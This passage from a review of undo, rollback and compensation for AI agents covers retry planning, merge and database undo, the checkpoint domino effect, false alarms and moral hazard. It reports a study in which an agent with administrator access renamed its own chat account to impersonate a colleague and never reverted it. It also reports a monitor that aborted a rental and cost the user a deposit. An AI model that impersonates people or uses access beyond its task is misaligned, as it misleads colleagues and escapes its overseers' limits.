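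Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this. The second model could mistake a new payment for a repeat, or a repeat for a new payment, and they acknowledge that an attacker might mislead it.

Keeping the original key outside the checkpoint would be simpler when the bank supports keys. If the restored agent repeated the transfer exactly, the bank would return the first transfer's result. If the agent changed the amount, a bank that follows Stripe's rules would reject the request rather than pay twice. The runtime would still need to match the restored agent's call to the right key, which it could often do from the call's place in the workflow.

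### Choosing when to retry

An agent with an unexplained timeout can check, wait, retry, compensate or ask a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built a system that chooses among these by keeping a list of everything that might have happened. Write B for the set of possible situations. After the system takes action a and observes o, the new set is

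B′ = {f(s, a) : s is in B and s predicts o},

where f(s, a) is the situation that action a produces from s. Put simply, the system removes every possibility that doesn't fit what it has just seen and updates the rest.

Suppose the $1,200 payment service has no keys, but its records are accurate and it guarantees that any request takes effect within two minutes or not at all.

| Step | Result | What might have happened to the first request |
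|---|---|---|
| The request times out | No information | It never arrived, it went through, or it is still in progress |
| The system checks the records at once | No charge | It never arrived, or it is still in progress |
| The system waits two minutes and checks again | No charge | It never arrived |
| The system retries | Charge confirmed | |

The system blocks any action that could do new harm in even one remaining situation, however unlikely. It therefore can't retry after the first check. Without the two-minute guarantee, it could never rule out a slow request and would have to ask a person. It applies the same rule to compensating actions, because a refund can time out too.

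Zhu and colleagues tested the system in 37 simulated situations. A planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28 safely, but so did three simpler methods, including a fixed rule that checks and waits before doing anything else. All four used the same safety check and caused no new harm. The planner spent about 2% less in simulated fees than a set of simple rules, but took almost 70 times as long to choose its actions.

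In a second experiment, two small language models chose the actions, and the same safety check blocked dangerous actions. The models' input always included the evidence, and in half of the runs it also included the planner's recommendation.

| What the model received | Tasks completed safely, out of 58 | Unsafe actions proposed and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 9 | 317 |
| Evidence and a recommendation | 30 | 123 |

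These models clearly did better when told what to do than when given the facts and left to decide. Zhu and colleagues didn't test recommendations from the simple rules, which had matched the planner in the first experiment and would be much easier to build. A stronger model might also need less advice.

The system's main weakness is that it needs a complete list of how each service might behave, including possible delays. Zhu and colleagues wrote that list themselves. Li notes that few real services specify how long a request can remain in progress, and without that information even a perfect planner can't safely retry a payment that has no key.

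## Where do rollback and compensation break down?

Rollback and compensation fail when other people have already changed, seen or relied on the result of an agent's action. They also fail when another party refuses to cooperate, and they can't begin until somebody notices the mistake. Partial remedies exist for most of these problems, but researchers have rarely tested them. The survey *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which 27 offer a way to roll back and none reports how often recovery from bad data succeeds or what resources it requires.

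### Restoring over someone else's work

Suppose an agent enters the wrong arrival date in a shared itinerary, and a colleague then adds a dinner reservation further down the page. If the agent restores the copy it saved before its edit, it corrects the date but also deletes the reservation.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

- *Restore always* puts the saved copy back regardless of what has happened since.
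- *Restore if unchanged* puts it back only if nobody has edited the file after the agent.
- *Three-way merge* compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. This separates the agent's changes from later ones, so the merge can remove the agent's and keep the rest.

| After the agent's edit | Restore always | Restore if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Undid the edit | Undid the edit | Undid the edit |
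| Someone edited another paragraph | Undid the edit but erased the later work | Left the file alone | Undid the edit and kept the later work |
| Someone edited the same line | Undid the edit but erased the later work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

The merge is the best of the three for text, but it compares only the words, not their meaning. If the colleague had booked the dinner for the wrong arrival date, the merge would correct the arrival date but keep the dinner on a night when the traveller isn't there. When a method leaves the file alone, a person still has to reconcile the two sets of changes.

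Git's undo commands have similar problems. A *soft reset* to the previous commit takes the latest commit off a branch without changing the files. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the contributor's commit and kept the agent's mistake. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches, the reset left the files as they were but did not restore Git's record that a merge was in progress. A developer who committed again would get an ordinary commit instead of a merge.

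The agent created a table in a SQLite database and then undid this by deleting the table. If someone had added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row too. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have counted the undo as a success.

A conditional update worked better. If an agent has wrongly changed a room's price from $300 to $30, the undo can tell the database to set the price to $300 only if it is still $30. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of undo restored the old value and kept changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, it did nothing. The database also checks and writes in one operation, whereas a program that checks a file and then restores it leaves a short gap in which someone can save a change. Waghmare and Sufi made their changes one after another, so they did not test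 that gap.

These experiments show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does, because the researchers chose small cases to probe particular undo methods. The problem also occurs in real software. Zheng and colleagues' survey of agent frameworks includes a reported issue in Cursor where undo reverts the work of unrelated agents. Giving each agent its own branch or working copy avoids most such collisions until someone merges the results.

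### Work that nobody saved

A rollback can't restore something that no program has saved. For example, an agent might close a browser tab while a user is still writing in it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this case by typing drafts into web forms, closing the tab, and trying to recover the text by opening the address again or using the browser's command to reopen a closed tab.

| Where the draft was | Open the address again | Reopen the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopen the tab, Safari |
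|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Waghmare and Sufi ran the Safari tests differently, so the browser may not explain all of the difference. But the table shows that closing a tab was harmless on one page and destroyed the draft on another, so a single label for "close tab" can't be accurate. An agent should therefore work in tabs it opened itself, or copy any unsaved text before closing someone else's.

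### What people have already seen

If an agent posts a salary list in a company-wide channel, deleting the message stops more people from reading it, but those who already read it still know what it said. They may also have acted on it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* gives the example of a market price that competitors have already reacted to.

At this point, the best anyone can do is make amends. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) describes all computing as memories, guesses and apologies. The paper is about large services that run on many computers, each with an incomplete view of the data. A memory is what a computer has recorded, a guess is an action based on that memory, and an apology is whatever the business does when the guess turns out wrong. The description fits agents well, since an agent's context rarely contains everything relevant to its next action.

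One of their examples is a bank that adds a $100 cheque to a customer's balance before the cheque has cleared. When the cheque bounces, the bank takes back the $100 and charges a $30 fee. As with the mistaken deposit in the discussion of sagas, the bank can correct its records but can't undo any spending the customer did in the meantime.

A correction can still prevent further harm if it arrives in time. If the traveller learns quickly that the confirmation email was wrong, they won't buy an $80 concert ticket for that evening. A company can also make some leaked information useless, for example by cancelling a password that an agent posted in public, but it can't do that for salaries or medical records.

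A correction should go to everyone who received the original message, so the agent's runtime must record the recipients. Silently deleting the message can make things worse, because people who have already read it will still believe it.

Helland and Campbell also recommend stricter checks when more is at stake, as the choice-by-value method for sagas does. In their example, a bank clears cheques below $10,000 using local information but verifies larger ones against every copy of the account. Similarly, an agent could make a restaurant reservation on a reasonable guess, since it is easy to cancel. It should hold back a message containing personal data until someone has checked the recipients, because an apology would not make the data private again.

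### When other agents have built on the mistake

An agent's mistake can spread to other agents before anyone corrects it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output without questioning it, whereas a human colleague might have checked it. Undoing the original mistake then doesn't undo the work that other agents have based on it.

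Rolling back all the affected agents can be surprisingly expensive, because each rollback may force another. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a paper first published in 1975, dealt with this *domino effect* among programs that exchange messages. Here is how it could happen to two agents planning a trip:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Both agents start |
| 9:05 | The flight agent sends the hotel agent an arrival date |
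| 9:10 | The hotel agent saves a checkpoint |
| 9:15 | The hotel agent tells the flight agent which hotel it has chosen |
| 9:20 | The flight agent saves a checkpoint |
| 9:25 | The flight agent sends a new arrival time |
| 9:40 | The flight agent discovers a mistake it made at 9:22 |

1. The flight agent restores its 9:20 checkpoint, which discards the arrival time it sent at 9:25.
2. The hotel agent has used that arrival time, so it must return to a checkpoint from before 9:25. Its latest one is from 9:10.
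3. This discards the hotel it chose at 9:15. The flight agent's 9:20 checkpoint includes that choice, so the flight agent must go back to 9:00.
4. This in turn discards the arrival date from 9:05. The hotel agent's 9:10 checkpoint includes that date, so the hotel agent has to start again too.

Both agents have therefore lost all their work since 9:00 because of a mistake made at 9:22. If they had made real bookings, each rollback could also have incurred a cancellation fee.

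Elnozahy and colleagues divide recovery methods for such systems into those that use only checkpoints and those that also keep a log. With *coordinated* checkpoints, the agents save their states together, so that no saved state includes a message its sender hasn't yet sent. If both agents had done this at 9:20, they would have lost only 20 minutes of work.

With a log, a crashed program can replay the messages it received and return to where it was, without disturbing other programs. Replay is less useful for agents, because a language model may respond differently the second time. It also assumes that the original messages were correct. If the arrival time sent at 9:25 was wrong, the hotel agent has to redo the work that depended on it, even if the message was logged perfectly.

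*Always-On Agents* describes a more selective repair, which withdraws everything derived from a bad record and then restores only what passes a check. This requires a complete account of what was derived from what, which agents often destroy when they summarise their memories. For example, an agent might turn a mistaken note about one trip into a general statement that the traveller likes to arrive on the 13th. Deleting the note would leave the general statement, which could still affect the next trip.

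### Compensating across companies

Coordination is harder when the agents belong to different companies. The traveller's agent might hand the car booking to the rental company's agent, which doesn't have the plan for the whole trip. If the trip falls through, the rental company's agent has no instructions for cancelling the booking.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes attaching those instructions to the permission itself. Agents can carry permissions as *tokens*, digital credentials that state what the holder may do. A token for booking a car would also include instructions for cancelling the booking, so any agent that received the token would have them.

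The idea is sensible but untested, and it leaves two problems. Many tokens work without contact with the company that issued them, so there is no quick way to tell every agent that the trip is cancelled. It is also unclear who is legally responsible for the cancellation if the rental company's agent caused the failure but the traveller's agent issued the token.

One program should also keep the list of compensations and assign each to a single agent. Otherwise, two agents could request the same refund, or one could cancel the flight while another is still looking for a replacement car.

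### When the compensation fails

In the main example from *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, an agent helps someone rent an apartment. It pays a deposit to take the apartment off the market, and the user will lose the deposit if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor detects the excessive request and stops the whole process. The user's data is safe, but the user loses the deposit, which no compensating action can recover, and receives only an error message.

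A person could have negotiated, or decided to hand over more data to save the deposit. The paper argues that the system should let the user choose which loss to accept before it aborts. In this case, the monitor could have blocked the documents without ending the application, which would have kept both options open.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists six alternatives to blocking or allowing an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back. For the apartment, modifying the request to send only the documents the application required might have been enough.

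When a compensation fails, the right response depends on why:

| Reason for the failure | Would a retry help? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's server is briefly down | Yes | Retry with the same idempotency key, and alert a person well before the cancellation deadline |
| The seller refuses a refund | No | Ask a person, who can appeal or dispute the charge |
| The agent's permission has expired | Only with new permission | Ask whoever granted it |
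| The undo period has passed | No | Stop, report the loss and suggest ways to reduce it, such as changing the date |

Helland and Campbell recommend sending such problems to a person, and writing software to handle them only if that becomes too expensive. This is good advice for agents too, because a model is most likely to improvise badly in unusual cases.

But the person may be asleep when a deadline arrives. Suppose the car booking has failed, the traveller isn't answering, and the hotel's cancellation fee is again about to rise from $50 to $300 at 6 p.m. Suppose also that rebooking the room later would cost an extra $100.

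| | Traveller would have cancelled | Traveller would have kept the room |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels before 6 p.m. | Loses $50 | Loses $150 |
| Agent waits | Loses $300 | Loses nothing |

If p is the probability that the traveller would have cancelled, the agent should cancel when

50p + 150(1 − p) < 300p,

which means when p is above 37.5%. The agent can't know p precisely, which is another reason to settle its permission to cancel when the traveller approves the trip.

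### Mistakes that nobody notices

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back. No undo mechanism would have helped, because the agent did not recognise that anything had gone wrong.

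The same study examined 95 failed runs from other systems in which several agents worked together. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and much of the run then passed before the failure became visible. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to one in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the agent's next action but kept the false belief behind it. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored.

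These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the study included only failed runs and so excluded every run in which an agent recovered. A language model also annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. The agents wrote programs and answered questions without changing outside systems, so the runs can't show how long a wrong payment or deletion would go unnoticed.

Companies should base the undo period on how long they usually take to discover their mistakes. A host that keeps deleted data for 48 hours can't restore it if someone finds the mistake on the third day. Checking the outside system can reveal mistakes sooner. For example, an agent that looked at the list of chat users after sending its question might have found the real Alex Turner.

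### Alarms that undo good work

More sensitive checks catch more mistakes, but they also raise more false alarms. If every alarm triggers a rollback, the system will sometimes discard correct work. STRATUS would have undone a correct repair in the hotel-booking run if it had checked before the repaired programs finished restarting.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a fairly good detector. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks and makes a serious mistake in 50. A detector catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the good tasks:

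- 50 × 0.8 = 40 correct alarms
- 950 × 0.1 = 95 false alarms

About 70% of the 135 rollbacks would undo good work. The agent could redo a file edit, but it might not be able to rebook a cancelled hotel room at the same price.

An alarm should pause the agent first and trigger a rollback only after a second check, unless the damage is growing quickly. The system should save the current state before it restores an old one, so that someone can reverse a mistaken rollback.

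Several alarms close together deserve more attention than a single one. In an example from *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a coding agent misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file, which produces misleading output and makes its next diagnosis worse. The paper proposes, as a testable hypothesis, that incidents follow a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident raises the chance of more. If it is right, a person should take over after a cluster of incidents, even if the agent appears to have fixed each one.

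### Does an undo button encourage carelessness?

A reliable undo might lead people to take more risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that developers may put less effort into oversight and users may watch their agents less closely, leaving whoever runs the rollback system to bear the cost. It suggests insurance terms as a possible remedy. An insurer could, for example, charge more for agents that need frequent rollbacks.

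The worry comes from economics and car safety research, where some have argued that drivers with seatbelts or better brakes take more risks. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* notes that this effect is still debated for cars and that nobody has measured it for agents in real use.

The nearest evidence is about how people delegate. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send email. The students gave it wide freedom to find a document or plan a schedule. But when it had to email a professor, they rated their trust in it at an average of only 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve the action first at 4.65. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even though they rated the result a success.

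This suggests that people delegate more freely when mistakes are private and easy to reverse. But the tasks differed in other ways, and Pochampally and colleagues did not test an undo button. Delegating more is also reasonable if the undo works.

People may also become careless about actions the undo doesn't cover. Suppose that without an undo, an agent makes 80 reversible mistakes a month costing $10 each and 20 irreversible ones costing $100 each, or $2,800 in total. A perfect undo removes the cost of the reversible ones. But if users then check less and both kinds of mistake double, the 40 irreversible mistakes cost $4,000, more than the original total. In this example, the undo leaves the company worse off once irreversible mistakes rise by more than 40%.

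People are more likely to make this error if an undo button appears to reverse more than it does. Claude Code's rewind, for example, doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands. The button should therefore list the effects it can't reverse, and the agent should still ask before causing them.
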